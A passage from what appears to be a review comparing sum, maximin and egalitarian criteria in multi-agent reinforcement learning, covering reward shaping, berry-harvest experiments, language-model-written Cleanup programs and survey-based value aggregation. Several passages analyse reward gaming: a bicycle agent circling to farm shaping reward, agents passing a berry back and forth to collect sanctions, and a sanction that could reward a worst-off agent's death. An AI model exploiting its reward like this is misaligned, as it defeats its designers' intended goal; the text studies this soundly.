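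The missed-chance version requires more, because the agent, or the program that computes its reward, has to work out what would have happened to the minimum under each action the agent did not take. This is a short calculation on a small grid, but among couriers or language models it would mean predicting how everyone else would have responded.

A designer could instead apply maximin to whole norms, as Rawls applied it to institutions, by comparing the minimum well-being under each norm over complete episodes. The agents would then not need to see one another's well-being, but the designer would still have to measure it.

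### When an added reward changes the best policy

Adding a term to an agent's reward can have unintended effects. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every step and gets 100 for reaching its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forwards and a step back now earn a total of (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, and the bicycle can repeat this forever. If future rewards count as much as present ones, it earns more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a real case from 1998 in which a simulated cyclist rode in circles because its designers had rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising movement away from it.

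Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later. If γ is 1, the additions along a path are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. The potentials in between cancel, leaving the last potential minus the first. If all episodes end with the same potential, the additions have the same total whatever the agent does on the way, so they cannot change which policy is best. The potentials in between also cancel when γ is smaller. In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the agent gains 3 for each step forward and loses 3 for each step back, so a step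 in each direction again lowers the total reward by 2.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the original rewards, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best in some environments, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment in question.

The RAWL·E sanction is not potential-based, because it depends only on the direction of a change. Suppose a thrown berry raises the minimum from 5 days to 15, and the minimum then falls by one day per step back to 5. Potential-based shaping, with the minimum as the potential and γ = 1, would add +10 and then −1 ten times, for a total of 0. An agent whose comparisons covered all these changes would get 0.4 − 10 × 0.4 = −3.6 under the RAWL·E equation, but +0.4 under the experiment's description if it had no other chance to help.

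Agents could exploit the rewards as the bicycle does. Suppose two agents have well-being of 25 and 5, and the other two have 20 each. The agent with 25 throws a berry to the agent with 5, which leaves both with 15, and gets 0.9. The recipient throws the berry back and gets 0.5. Under the equation, it also gets −0.4 for lowering the minimum. Under the experiment's description, it gets no penalty, because no single action could have raised the minimum while the two were tied. The berry is then back where it started, and the two agents can repeat the exchange. Baseline agents could do the same for 0.5 a throw, so the fault lies partly in the ordinary rewards. Woodgate and colleagues don't report any such exchanges, and the higher minimum suggests that at least some throws helped. But the number of throws doesn't show how many berries fed a hungry agent and how many went back and forth.

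A potential-based sanction would guarantee that the best policy stayed the same, so an agent that did best by eating its own berries would still do best by eating them. That would defeat the purpose of RAWL·E, which is to make agents give up something they would otherwise keep. Because the method has to change the best policy, the designer loses the guarantee and has to check the results by experiment, as Woodgate and colleagues did. They acknowledge another drawback, that putting ethical and personal aims on one numerical scale implicitly sets a rate of exchange between them. The designer could make that rate explicit by rewarding each agent at every step with a fixed amount per day of minimum well-being. The agent would then gain more from a larger or longer-lasting improvement, and the berry exchange would bring no extra sanction once the minimum had fallen again.

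These theorems concern a single learner. When several agents learn together, what is best for one depends on what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based additions leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. But like different starting estimates in Q-learning, the additions influence which actions the agents explore, and so can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

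For norms, this offers a gentler alternative to the RAWL·E sanction. Where several norms are already stable, as in the driving game, a potential based on the minimum might steer the population towards the one that is best for the worst-off without changing any agent's incentive to follow it. Devlin and Kudenko cite earlier experiments in which potential-based additions made agents more likely to reach an equilibrium with higher rewards, though none used the minimum as the potential. The method would not help where every stable norm leaves the worst-off agent hungry, because the designer then has to change what agents gain from helping.

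## PriENE: the sum and the minimum tested side by side

The RAWL·E experiments included no agents trained to maximise the sum of welfare. Woodgate and Ajmeri compared this criterion with maximin in another simulated berry harvest. They trained one society on each of four ethical principles and a fifth on PriENE, a method that averages the sanctions from several principles.

### Four principles and three sanctions

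Much like RAWL·E agents, the agents learn from their ordinary reward plus a sanction, but the societies differ in what the sanction depends on. Let uᵢ be the well-being of agent i, n the number of living agents and μ their average well-being.

- Egoistic agents have no sanction and learn from their ordinary reward alone.
- Utilitarian agents track the total, u₁ + … + uₙ.
- Maximin agents track the minimum, min uᵢ.
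- Egalitarian agents track the sum of everyone's distances from the average, |u₁ − μ| + … + |uₙ − μ|.

An agent calculates its quantity (the total, the minimum or the distances from the average) before and after it acts. The sanction is positive if the total or the minimum has risen or the distances have shrunk, and negative if the quantity has moved the other way. A PriENE agent calculates all three sanctions and adds their average to its reward. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention other ways to combine the sanctions, such as using the most common one, but report results only for the average.

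Suppose four agents have well-being of 12, 9, 7 and 4. The total is 32, the minimum is 4 and the distances from the average add up to 10. The table shows the sanctions for four possible changes, with +1 for a reward and −1 for a penalty.

| Well-being afterwards | Total | Minimum | Distances | Utilitarian | Maximin | Egalitarian | PriENE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 9, 7, 5) | 32 | 5 | 8 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.67 |
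| (13, 9, 7, 3.5) | 32.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |
| (11, 9, 8, 4) | 32 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.33 |
| (10, 8, 6, 4) | 28 | 4 | 8 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

When the best-off agent gives 1 to the worst-off, the total stays the same, so a utilitarian agent gets no reward but a maximin agent does. If the best-off agent instead gains 1 and the worst-off loses 0.5, the utilitarian agent gets a reward and the maximin agent gets a penalty.

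The egalitarian sanction agrees with maximin in both cases, but it also rewards helping the agent with 7, who is below average but not the worst-off. It even rewards the change to (10, 8, 6, 4), which harms three agents and helps nobody, because it brings the agents' levels closer together. Philosophers call this levelling down. PriENE's average is 0 in this case, so a PriENE agent gets no penalty for making the change.

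### Results of the colours harvest

In this harvest, each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Agents can again throw berries to one another. Woodgate and Ajmeri ran 1,000 episodes, each ending after 200 steps or when all the agents had died. They scored the societies by the berries each agent had accumulated by the end, and reported these averages:

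| Society | Total berries | Fewest berries | Most berries | Length in steps | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 69.12 | 2.06 | 35.48 | 95.08 | 0.43 |
| Utilitarian | 77.14 | 1.96 | 42.90 | 100.55 | 0.48 |
| Maximin | 79.51 | 2.09 | 37.95 | 106.20 | 0.42 |
| Egalitarian | 65.82 | 3.23 | 29.28 | 94.83 | 0.38 |
| PriENE | 78.64 | 2.81 | 35.00 | 106.85 | 0.37 |

Neither the utilitarian nor the maximin society scored best on the criterion it was trained on. The maximin society had the highest total, and the egalitarian society had the highest minimum. The maximin society also scored higher than the utilitarian one on both criteria. The two criteria conflict over the egalitarian society, because it also had the lowest total. Its worst-off agent got 1.14 more berries than the maximin society's, but the group as a whole got 13.69 fewer.

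The maximin society got 2.37 more berries in total than the utilitarian one. Its worst-off agent got only 0.13 more and its best-off agent got 4.95 fewer, so the agents in between must have got 7.19 more combined. Maximin training seems to have benefited mainly agents that were neither best-off nor worst-off at the end.

In a summary of this research, Woodgate writes that PriENE societies were fairer and more sustainable than societies with a single principle. That is true of the Gini index and episode length, but PriENE came second to the egalitarian society on the minimum and second to the maximin society on the total.

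### How firm the differences are

Woodgate and Ajmeri call these results preliminary. They give averages without standard deviations or significance tests, so we can't tell whether the differences are due to chance. With 1,000 independent episodes per society, the gap of 0.13 in the minimum would be within two standard errors if the standard deviation were about 1.5 berries or more, which is quite plausible. Even less variation would be enough for the gap of 0.03 between the maximin and egoistic societies. For the gap of 2.37 in the total to be within two standard errors, the standard deviation would have to be about 26 berries or more, which we can't rule out either.

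The egalitarian society's lead on the minimum is harder to attribute to chance. Variation between episodes could explain it only if the standard deviation were about 13 berries, but the averages are only 2 to 3. However, these calculations don't account for variation between training runs. If Woodgate and Ajmeri trained each society only once, another run might have produced a different ranking, however many episodes they tested.

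The comparison also doesn't yet test norms. Woodgate and colleagues recorded which behaviours RAWL·E agents shared, but Woodgate and Ajmeri report no emerged norms for PriENE and leave social norms to future work. We therefore don't know whether the maximin agents threw more berries than the utilitarian agents, or under what conditions. Woodgate and Ajmeri published the PriENE study as a three-page extended abstract in June 2025, and no fuller version seems to have followed.

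### Why a training signal can miss its own target

Agents rewarded for raising the total could end up with a lower total than agents rewarded for raising the minimum, because they receive the sanction after each action, while the score depends on everything that happens in an episode. There are several ways that rewarding actions that raise the total could fail to produce the highest total in this harvest, though none of the following explanations has been tested.

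One possibility is that the sanctions, like RAWL·E's, ignore the size of a change. Suppose an agent's next three actions change the total by +1, +1 and −10. The total falls by 8, but a utilitarian agent gets two rewards and one penalty, so the sanctions encourage the whole sequence. Sanctions proportional to the change would avoid this problem.

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a family of training objectives that do take size into account. A parameter α sets how much an agent's gains count once it is doing well. In the standard version, the objective is the sum of the agents' expected returns at α = 0 and the sum of the logarithms of those returns at α = 1. As α grows without limit, the objective becomes the lowest expected return. A researcher could use this method to compare the sum and the minimum while keeping the rest of the training the same.

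Longer survival could also explain the maximin society's entire lead in total berries. Its total was 3.1% higher than the utilitarian society's, but its episodes lasted 5.6% longer. Dividing the average total by the average length gives 0.767 berries per step for the utilitarian society and 0.749 for the maximin society, so the utilitarian agents gathered berries slightly faster.

This may happen because the maximin sanction rewards a throw that helps the worst-off, whereas the utilitarian sanction doesn't. An agent that survives because of the throw can keep collecting berries of its own colour, which agents limited to other colours cannot pick. It may also recover and finish in the middle of the group, which would fit the 7.19 extra berries there. However, agents that find more berries also live longer, so the extra berries may have caused the longer episodes instead. Fixed-length episodes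 in which no agent can die would help separate the two explanations.

The maximin society's minimum was barely higher than the egoists', and survival does not explain why. The cause may be that the agents learned from a sanction based on well-being, while Woodgate and Ajmeri measured berries. In the RAWL·E allotments, maximin agents raised the minimum well-being by half but the fewest berries eaten by only 19%. The PriENE results don't include well-being, so it could have improved similarly there without being reported.

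The sanctions also count only living agents, so a maximin agent can get a reward when the worst-off agent dies, a risk that the RAWL·E description did not rule out. The scores must include dead agents, because no society's episodes averaged more than 107 of a possible 200 steps, which means that everyone died before the end in at least 46% of them. An agent that dies early with two berries therefore still sets the minimum for the episode, but it no longer affects the survivors' sanctions.

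The egalitarian sanction has the same flaw, since the death also brings the survivors closer to their average. Yet the egalitarian society had the highest minimum. Perhaps its agents learned to help others more readily because they got a reward for helping anyone well below average, while maximin agents got one only for helping the agent at the bottom.

### Credit assignment and temptation

Learning from a total is also difficult because an agent may be rewarded for a berry that someone else found. Working out whose action produced the reward is called the credit assignment problem. According to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), training agents to maximise their joint utility produces such spurious rewards, and the problem gets worse as the number of agents increases.

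Experiments in a simulated market of companies and investors fit this warning. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), agents trained on everyone's summed rewards failed to find the policies with the highest total reward once there were more than two companies and two investors. The paper suggests credit assignment as the cause but does not isolate it.

PriENE agents should suffer less from this credit assignment problem, because the sanction is added to their own ordinary rewards. Maximin agents can also get credit for what others do, so credit assignment would explain the results only if it disrupted the utilitarian sanction more than the maximin one. That could happen if the before-and-after comparison of well-being includes other agents' moves, because a berry found by any agent changes the total, while the minimum depends on the worst-off agent.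 If each agent compares well-being immediately before and after its own action, this explanation largely fails.

A fairness measure can also be better than the sum at discouraging selfish actions. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, study agents that add up the logarithms of payoffs, giving their own a weight of 1 and the other agent's a weight of α. Suppose two agents who cooperate get 4 each and two who defect get 3 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 2. By their formula, mutual cooperation is stable if α is at least:

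(log 5 − log 4) / (log 4 − log 2) = 0.32

If the agents add up plain payoffs instead, α must be at least (5 − 4) / (4 − 2) = 0.5 to sustain cooperation. With α at 0.4, agents who add plain payoffs both defect and get a total of 6, while agents who use logarithms can sustain cooperation and get a total of 8. Logarithms help because they make the defector's gain from 4 to 5 smaller relative to the other agent's loss from 4 to 2.

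This is a general reason why training for fairness may produce a higher total, but it doesn't apply directly to PriENE. A defection here lowers both the total and the minimum, and PriENE's sanctions don't depend on the size of the drop, so they would penalise it equally under either principle.

### Other experiments with several principles

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Egoism, utilitarianism and egalitarianism in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combine three similar aims in a different way. Each agent's overall objective is:

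own reward + λᵤ × average reward − λₑ × average squared distance from the average reward

The designer chooses the weights λᵤ and λₑ. Agents learn selfish policies from their own information, and a central "federation" learns policies for the average and for equality. A penalty on the differences between these policies pulls them together. Unlike PriENE's sanctions, the objective depends on the size of gains and losses. It has no maximin term, and its equality term could also favour levelling down.

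Dong and colleagues report that this approach did better than several others on both total reward and equality. It pursues all three aims at once, so we cannot tell from its success which aim produced which result. The comparisons with single-aim agents are more useful here.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons in *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, while testing a version that agents can choose to join. In three games about sharing limited resources, agents that learned only from their own rewards were among those with the highest total reward, while agents trained on the average reward had lower totals. In the job scheduling game, the average-reward agents scored better on equality than the new method. Like PriENE's maximin agents, they did well on a measure they were not trained on.

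Training on the minimum did not bring the same benefit in two other games, Cleanup and Harvest, where selfish behaviour can ruin a shared supply of apples. A method labelled "MIN" failed to learn an efficient policy in these games with either three or five agents. We therefore can't expect maximin agents to achieve a higher total in general. Unlike the MIN agents, PriENE's maximin agents also received their ordinary rewards for finding food, which may have kept them foraging when the minimum gave them little guidance.

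When a designer selects among trained societies, choosing for total reward may also fail to produce the highest total. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares settings chosen for total reward with settings chosen for Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' payoffs and so falls sharply when one agent gets very little. In Cleanup with five agents, one method produced 1,710 apples in new runs with the setting chosen for Nash welfare and 1,405 with the setting chosen for total reward. The margins of error were 499 and 316, so the difference may be due to chance. The setting chosen for Nash welfare also still left one agent with nothing.

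## Cleanup and Gathering: fixed roles or rotation

A designer can use a criterion to choose among finished behaviours instead of building it into the agents' rewards, as in the PriENE experiments. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, did this in two simulated games. In Cleanup, choosing by the sum of the agents' returns led to programs in which the same agents always did the work that lowered their own returns, while choosing by the lowest return mostly led to programs in which agents took turns. In Gathering, choosing by the sum was enough to produce nearly equal returns.

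### The two games

Cleanup has a river and an orchard. Agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, but waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of new apples. In the original version, from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, the river starts so dirty that no apples grow until an agent cleans it. Cleaning has no direct penalty in that version, but an agent can't pick apples while it is at the river. In Gallego's version, which has ten agents and lasts 1,000 steps, each use of the cleaning beam also reduces the cleaner's reward by 1, although everyone who picks apples benefits.

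In Gathering, four agents collect apples that grow back after a fixed time, and they can shoot rivals to remove them temporarily. The game has no river, and every agent faces the same temptation to drive the others away and take their apples. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced the game with two players, each learning from its own reward. The players learned to shoot more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

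### One program for all the players

Gallego had already published the base method in March 2026, in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. A language model writes a short program that takes the state of the game and an agent's number and returns an action. All the agents run the same program, but it can use their numbers to send agent 3 to the river and agent 7 to the orchard. After a few test games, the model receives the average reward and rewrites the program.

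The method worked better when the model also received measures such as equality. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this raised output in Cleanup from 1.79 to 2.75 per step. Output is highest with a moderate number of cleaners. With too few, apples stop growing, and with too many, the extra cleaners reduce output. The average reward can be equally low in both cases, although they need opposite corrections. Low equality suggests too many cleaners, while apples running out early suggests too few.

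The May system adds a second AI agent, the researcher, which redesigns the process by which the first model writes programs. The researcher is Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent. It repeats these steps:

1. It reads the code and the results so far, then edits the first model's instructions, feedback, helper functions or number of rewrites.
2. The first model writes and refines a program under the new set-up.
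3. The simulator tests the program on new random seeds and scores it by either the total return or the lowest return of any agent.
4. The researcher keeps its edit if the score is the best so far, and otherwise undoes it.

The researcher cannot change the game or the scoring. Gallego ran the system eight times on Cleanup, twice for each combination of two program-writing models and two criteria. The four runs on Gathering all used the sum.

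### Similar output, different minimum

The table shows the averages for Cleanup. Output is the total return of all ten agents divided by the 1,000 steps, so multiplying it by 100 gives the average return per agent. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index.

| Program writer and criterion | Output per step | Average return | Lowest return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sum | 3.20 | 320 | −211 | 0.55 |
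| Gemini 3.1 Pro, maximin | 3.16 | 316 | 290 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sum | 3.12 | 312 | −196 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximin | 2.57 | 257 | 179 | 0.91 |

With Gemini, maximin lowered the average return by 4 and raised the lowest return by 501. Output per step does not show this difference. Under the sum, the other nine agents averaged 379, while the worst-off agent earned less than the 0 it would have earned by standing still for the whole game.

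Even the loss of 4 may be due to chance. The better of the two sum runs had an output of 3.25, so the other must have had about 3.15. The maximin runs had outputs of 3.19 and about 3.13, so the better maximin run beat the weaker sum run. The minimum is noisy too. In one maximin run, the researcher found that the same set-up could score 295 on one set of seeds and 100 on another, and it raised the number of test seeds from 5 to 12. That difference of 195 is still much smaller than the gap between −211 and 290.

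With Sonnet, maximin reduced the average return more clearly, by 55, while raising the lowest return by 375. Gallego attributes the loss to Sonnet's difficulty in writing programs with complex coordination. If that is right, the loss comes from Sonnet's limits and not from the game itself, though a designer who has to use Sonnet still faces the trade-off.

### Fixed cleaners and timed rotation

In the best sum run with Gemini, the program set the number of cleaners according to how dirty the river was. It used two when waste covered no more than 5% of the river and all ten when it covered more than 35%. But it always chose the agents with the lowest numbers, so agents 0 and 1 were on cleaning duty throughout, while agents 8 and 9 cleaned only when the river was very dirty.

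The best maximin run with Gemini divided the game into shifts of 50 steps. In each shift, the program gave every agent a role:

role = (agent number + number of completed shifts) mod 10

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. Agents with role 1, 4 or 8 cleaned, and the others picked apples. Agent 0, for example, picked apples in the first shift and cleaned in the second, fifth and ninth. Over the game's 20 shifts, every agent cleaned in six and picked apples in fourteen. The lowest return was 296, compared with −182 in the run with fixed cleaners, and output was 3.19, compared with 3.25.

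All four maximin runs had an explicit mechanism for sharing the cleaning, and none of the four sum runs did. Three of the maximin runs used timed rotation. In the fourth, which used Sonnet, all the agents cleaned together once waste covered more than 22% of the river and went back to picking apples when it fell below 8%.

Sonnet's two maximin runs show that the criteria can also favour different ways of sharing the work. Maximin favours joint cleaning, which had a lowest return of 200, compared with 154 for rotation. The sum favours rotation, which had an output of 2.93, while the reported average implies about 2.21 for joint cleaning. The average agent therefore gets about 72 more under rotation.

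The program-writing models had help in finding these mechanisms. Their original instructions were to maximise reward per agent. In one maximin run, the researcher changed the aim to maximising the lowest return and supplied a formula for rotation. The researcher also warned that if eight agents earned 200 and two lost 100, the score would be −100.

Gallego stresses that the researcher's own instructions contained no rotation formula and were the same under both criteria, apart from the name of the measure to improve. However, the instructions defined maximin with a reference to Rawls and suggested role assignment as a possible strategy. A capable language model could probably work out from the definition alone that permanent cleaners would score badly. The runs are therefore good evidence of what each criterion favours in Cleanup, but weaker evidence that the researcher discovered rotation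 by trial and error. All the runs used the same researcher model, and Gallego considers testing other models the most important next step.

### Why unequal costs matter

A simplified version of Cleanup shows why the criteria diverge. Suppose three agents clean in each shift and lose 10 each, while the other seven gain 25 each from apples. After 20 shifts, the returns are as follows.

| Arrangement | Returns | Total | Lowest |
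|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cleaners | −200 for three agents, 500 for seven | 2,900 | −200 |
| Rotation | 290 for all ten | 2,900 | 290 |

The river gets equally clean whoever does the work, so the sum criterion ranks fixed roles and rotation equally. If agents lose even one apple while walking between the orchard and the river, the sum favours fixed cleaners. Maximin would still favour rotation if changing places left every agent with 280 fewer apples, cutting the total from 2,900 to 100.

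Maximising the sum gives a program writer no reason to prefer either an unequal division of labour or a shared one, but fixed roles are simpler to program. As with the phone calls, maximin favours rotation only if payoffs are counted over a long enough period, because somebody loses 10 in every shift.

The work must also take something from whoever does it, even if only time, and a few agents must be able to do it for everyone. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, cleaning carries no direct penalty, yet five learning agents that gained from one another's rewards still split into eaters and cleaners. They collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest ate nothing. Agents with a penalty for inequality shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally, but their output was about 12% lower. Sharing the work therefore seems to reduce output more when agents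 have to learn it than when a program assigns the shifts.

Other experiments with learning agents found the same split. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), four agents trained on the group's reward got more reward in total than agents that gave part of their rewards to one another, but two of the four got none. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, warn that training on the collective return encourages some agents to clean all the time. Their alternative compares each agent's expected return with the group's average. When raising one would lower the other, the agent raises whichever is lower, as far as it can without reducing the higher.

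A concern for fairness doesn't necessarily lead to rotation. In the original Cleanup experiments, agents received a penalty for earning more than others. This made them much more cooperative, but groups of five settled on arrangements in which two agents consistently did a lot of cleaning.

### Near-equality in Gathering

In Gathering, the sum runs with Gemini had an average output of 2.49, or about 623 per agent, and the lowest return was 582. With Sonnet, the average return was 630 and the lowest was 576. Equality was 0.98 with Gemini and 0.96 with Sonnet.

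The best Gemini program assigned each agent the part of the map that it could reach before any other agent. Each agent then went for the apple in its territory that it could collect soonest, waiting if necessary beside a spot where one was about to grow back. No agent has to do a job that brings no apples, and because the agents are spread out, they waste little time racing for the same ones. Quick picking raises output because an apple starts to grow back only after an agent has picked it.

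Gallego did not run maximin on Gathering because maximising the sum had already produced nearly equal returns. With Gemini, a perfectly equal split of the same total would have raised the lowest return only from 582 to 623. Maximin might still have led to a different program, but it had little room to improve the result.

From the two games, Gallego concludes that fairness needs a special mechanism when agents must provide something and the burden is unequal, but is a by-product of efficiency when all agents need to show the same restraint. The experiments with learning agents give good support for the first claim, but the second is doubtful as a general rule. Commons Harvest, another game in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also requires restraint, because agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow. Yet one agent got almost all of the extra apples that the most productive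 group collected.

Agents who face equal temptations can still end up with unequal shares. Gallego's programs happened to divide the map so that each agent got a similar number of apples. If one territory had been poorer, as some plots were in the berry allotments, maximising the sum would have favoured sharing only if sharing raised the total.

### When the search fails

Gallego compared the system with GEPA, a method that improves only the instructions given to the program-writing model. One GEPA run with Sonnet and maximin produced a program in which everyone cleaned and nobody ate. Output was −2.87, so the agents lost 287 each on average, and equality was a perfect 1.00.

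Maximin does not favour this outcome, because the reported averages imply a lowest return of about −300 and the agents could all have had 0 by standing still. The search failed to find a better program. A designer who measured equality instead of the lowest return would have given this program a perfect score.

A search for the highest total return can also end with lower output than a maximin search. Gallego ran a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, once with each criterion. The sum run reached an output of 0.87 and a lowest return of −371, while the maximin run reached 1.71 and 137. The program from the maximin run is therefore better by both criteria. Gallego suggests that aiming for fairness pushes a weaker model towards structured coordination, such as rotating duties, which also raises output. This is plausible, but with only one run per criterion, the difference could be due to luck.

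### Whether agents would keep up the rotation

Gallego's agents all run the same program, so every agent adopts the norm from the start and none chooses whether to follow it. Gallego acknowledges that their cooperation results from planning for the whole group, not from an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The experiments therefore show which arrangements each criterion selects, but not which ones independent agents would maintain.

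In the simplified game, an agent that skips a cleaning shift to pick apples gains 35 in that shift, minus any loss from the dirtier river, so rotation may be unstable. Fixed roles are even harder to sustain, because a permanent cleaner ends with −200 and would do better doing nothing. Under rotation, every agent gets more than the 0 it would get if nobody cleaned. This resembles Rawls's argument about the strains of commitment.

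People can sustain a rotation without a central program. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. When players could tell one another apart and see who had cleaned recently, they cleaned more, earned more and tended to take turns, but cooperation broke down when the others all looked alike. Learning agents behaved similarly when they received a penalty for cleaning less than the group average and a smaller one for cleaning more. Among both people and agents, groups that took turns more had higher total returns, so rotation need not reduce output.

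Language-model agents that choose their own actions have had mixed results. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), groups of five played a variant of Cleanup several times. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 kept total cleaning high and maintained their returns, which is consistent with some of them specialising as cleaners. Agents based on GPT-6-Sol cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less, which is consistent with free-riding.

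Agents that prefer to share a burden may still have trouble coordinating whose turn it is. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* tested this in Escape Room, a game in which some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave and collect a reward. Without any record of past games, the same agents took the penalty every time. When each agent kept a running record of everyone's estimated rewards, the group shared the penalty but achieved only about a quarter of the best possible total, because the agents had no signal for whose turn was next. Gallego's rotating programs avoid this problem because every agent has its own number and reads the same clock.

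## European survey data: one consensus from many value systems

The games Cleanup and Gathering have built-in payoffs, but a norm that raises moral questions may have no payoffs to measure, and people may disagree about which values matter. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to combine many people's values into one consensus, which a designer could use to choose norms. In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) extended the method and applied it to a second survey. Changing an exponent, p, moves the result from a consensus they call utilitarian to an egalitarian one they link to Rawls.

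### From the median to the midpoint

In the 2024 version, a value system has four parts:

1. The values that matter in a given context, such as safety and freedom.
2. The alternatives, such as actions or policies.
3. A judgement of how far each alternative promotes or harms each value.
4. Preferences among the values.

People can share a value and still apply it differently. In an example from Lera-Leri and colleagues, people in Western cultures show respect at a funeral by wearing black, while those in Asian cultures favour white. The method assumes that everyone has the same values and alternatives, so it only has to combine their judgements and their preferences, in two separate steps.

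In each step, the consensus consists of the numbers xⱼ that make this distance as small as possible:

distance = (Σ wᵢ × |rᵢⱼ − xⱼ|^p)^(1/p)

Here rᵢⱼ is person i's number for entry j, wᵢ is that person's weight, and the sum runs over all people and entries. At p = 1, the consensus is the median, which minimises the total gap between people and the consensus. At p = 2, it is the mean. Larger gaps count for more as p grows, and at p = ∞ only the largest gap counts, so the consensus for a single entry is halfway between the lowest and highest numbers.

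Suppose ten people rate a proposed norm from 0 to 1, and the designer adopts it if the consensus is above 0.5. Nine of them rate it 0.2 and one rates it 1.0.

| p | Consensus | Total of the gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| ∞ | 0.60 | 4.00 | 0.40 |

Of these four, only p = ∞ leads the designer to adopt the norm. At p = ∞, the number of people on each side makes no difference, so the consensus would still be 0.6 if nine thousand people had rated the norm 0.2. For any finite p above 1, the consensus among the ten is 0.2 + 0.8 / (1 + 9^(1/(p − 1))), which is above 0.5 when p is greater than about 5.3.

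### Religion and divorce in 34 countries

Both papers use the European Values Study, a large survey, and treat each of 34 countries as one individual. Lera-Leri and colleagues stress that they chose a simplified example to illustrate the method, not to describe Europe. They considered two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its citizens who said religion was important in their lives, which ranged from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. The judgements of divorce and of same-sex couples as parents, each on a scale from −1 to 1, came from religious and non-religious citizens' answers to two other questions.

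The table shows the consensus preference for religiosity from the 2024 paper. A value above 0.5 means religiosity ranks first. The last two columns add an overall judgement of each action under the population-weighted consensus, calculated by multiplying each value's weight by the judgement of the action under that value and summing the results.

| p | Religiosity, equal weights | Religiosity, weighted by population | Score for same-sex parenthood | Score for divorce |
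|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.12 | 0.08 |

With population weights, the preferred value changes from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. The verdict on same-sex parenthood changes earlier, between p = 1 and p = 2. Populous countries such as Germany, France and Britain favour permissiveness, which keeps the consensus low at p = 1. At p = ∞ the population weights have no effect, and the consensus of 0.58 is the midpoint between Georgia and Czechia, which together have about 2% of the population covered.

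Some of these results are less firm than they look. Seventeen countries are at 0.48 or below and 17 are at 0.51 or above, so with equal weights, every number from 0.48 to 0.51 gives the same total distance. The reported consensus of 0.504 puts religiosity narrowly first, but 0.49 fits equally well and would put permissiveness first.

The judgements at p = ∞ are even less constrained, because the method minimises only the largest gap on any entry. That gap concerns non-religious people's view of same-sex parenthood, which ranges from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. The other three judgements can vary as long as they don't create a larger gap. This probably explains why the 2022 paper reports 0.234 for non-religious people's view of divorce and the 2024 paper reports 0.159. Both values are optimal, and so are some negative ones.

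### A Dutch consultation on energy

In the second survey, residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six energy policies in 2020 and explained their choices. An earlier study had used the points and explanations to estimate how each person ranked five values and which values they considered relevant to each policy. Lera-Leri and colleagues combined the results for 795 people.

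At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and the protection of nature tied for first place, ahead of leadership, cooperation and self-determination. At p = 2, cost-effectiveness had an average position of 2.14 and nature 2.53, while the other three were close to 2.9. At p = ∞, all five values had position 3, so the consensus ranked none above another.

The relevance judgements, where 1 means relevant and 0 means not, gave even less guidance at p = 1 and p = ∞. At p = 1 every entry was 0, because no value was judged relevant to any policy by a majority. Leadership came closest, with 45.2% of people linking it to the policy of letting the municipality take the lead. At p = ∞ every entry was 0.5, because each had at least one person at 0 and another at 1. The largest gap fell from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap rose from about 0.09 to 0.5. Only the mean showed how many people had linked each value to each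 policy.

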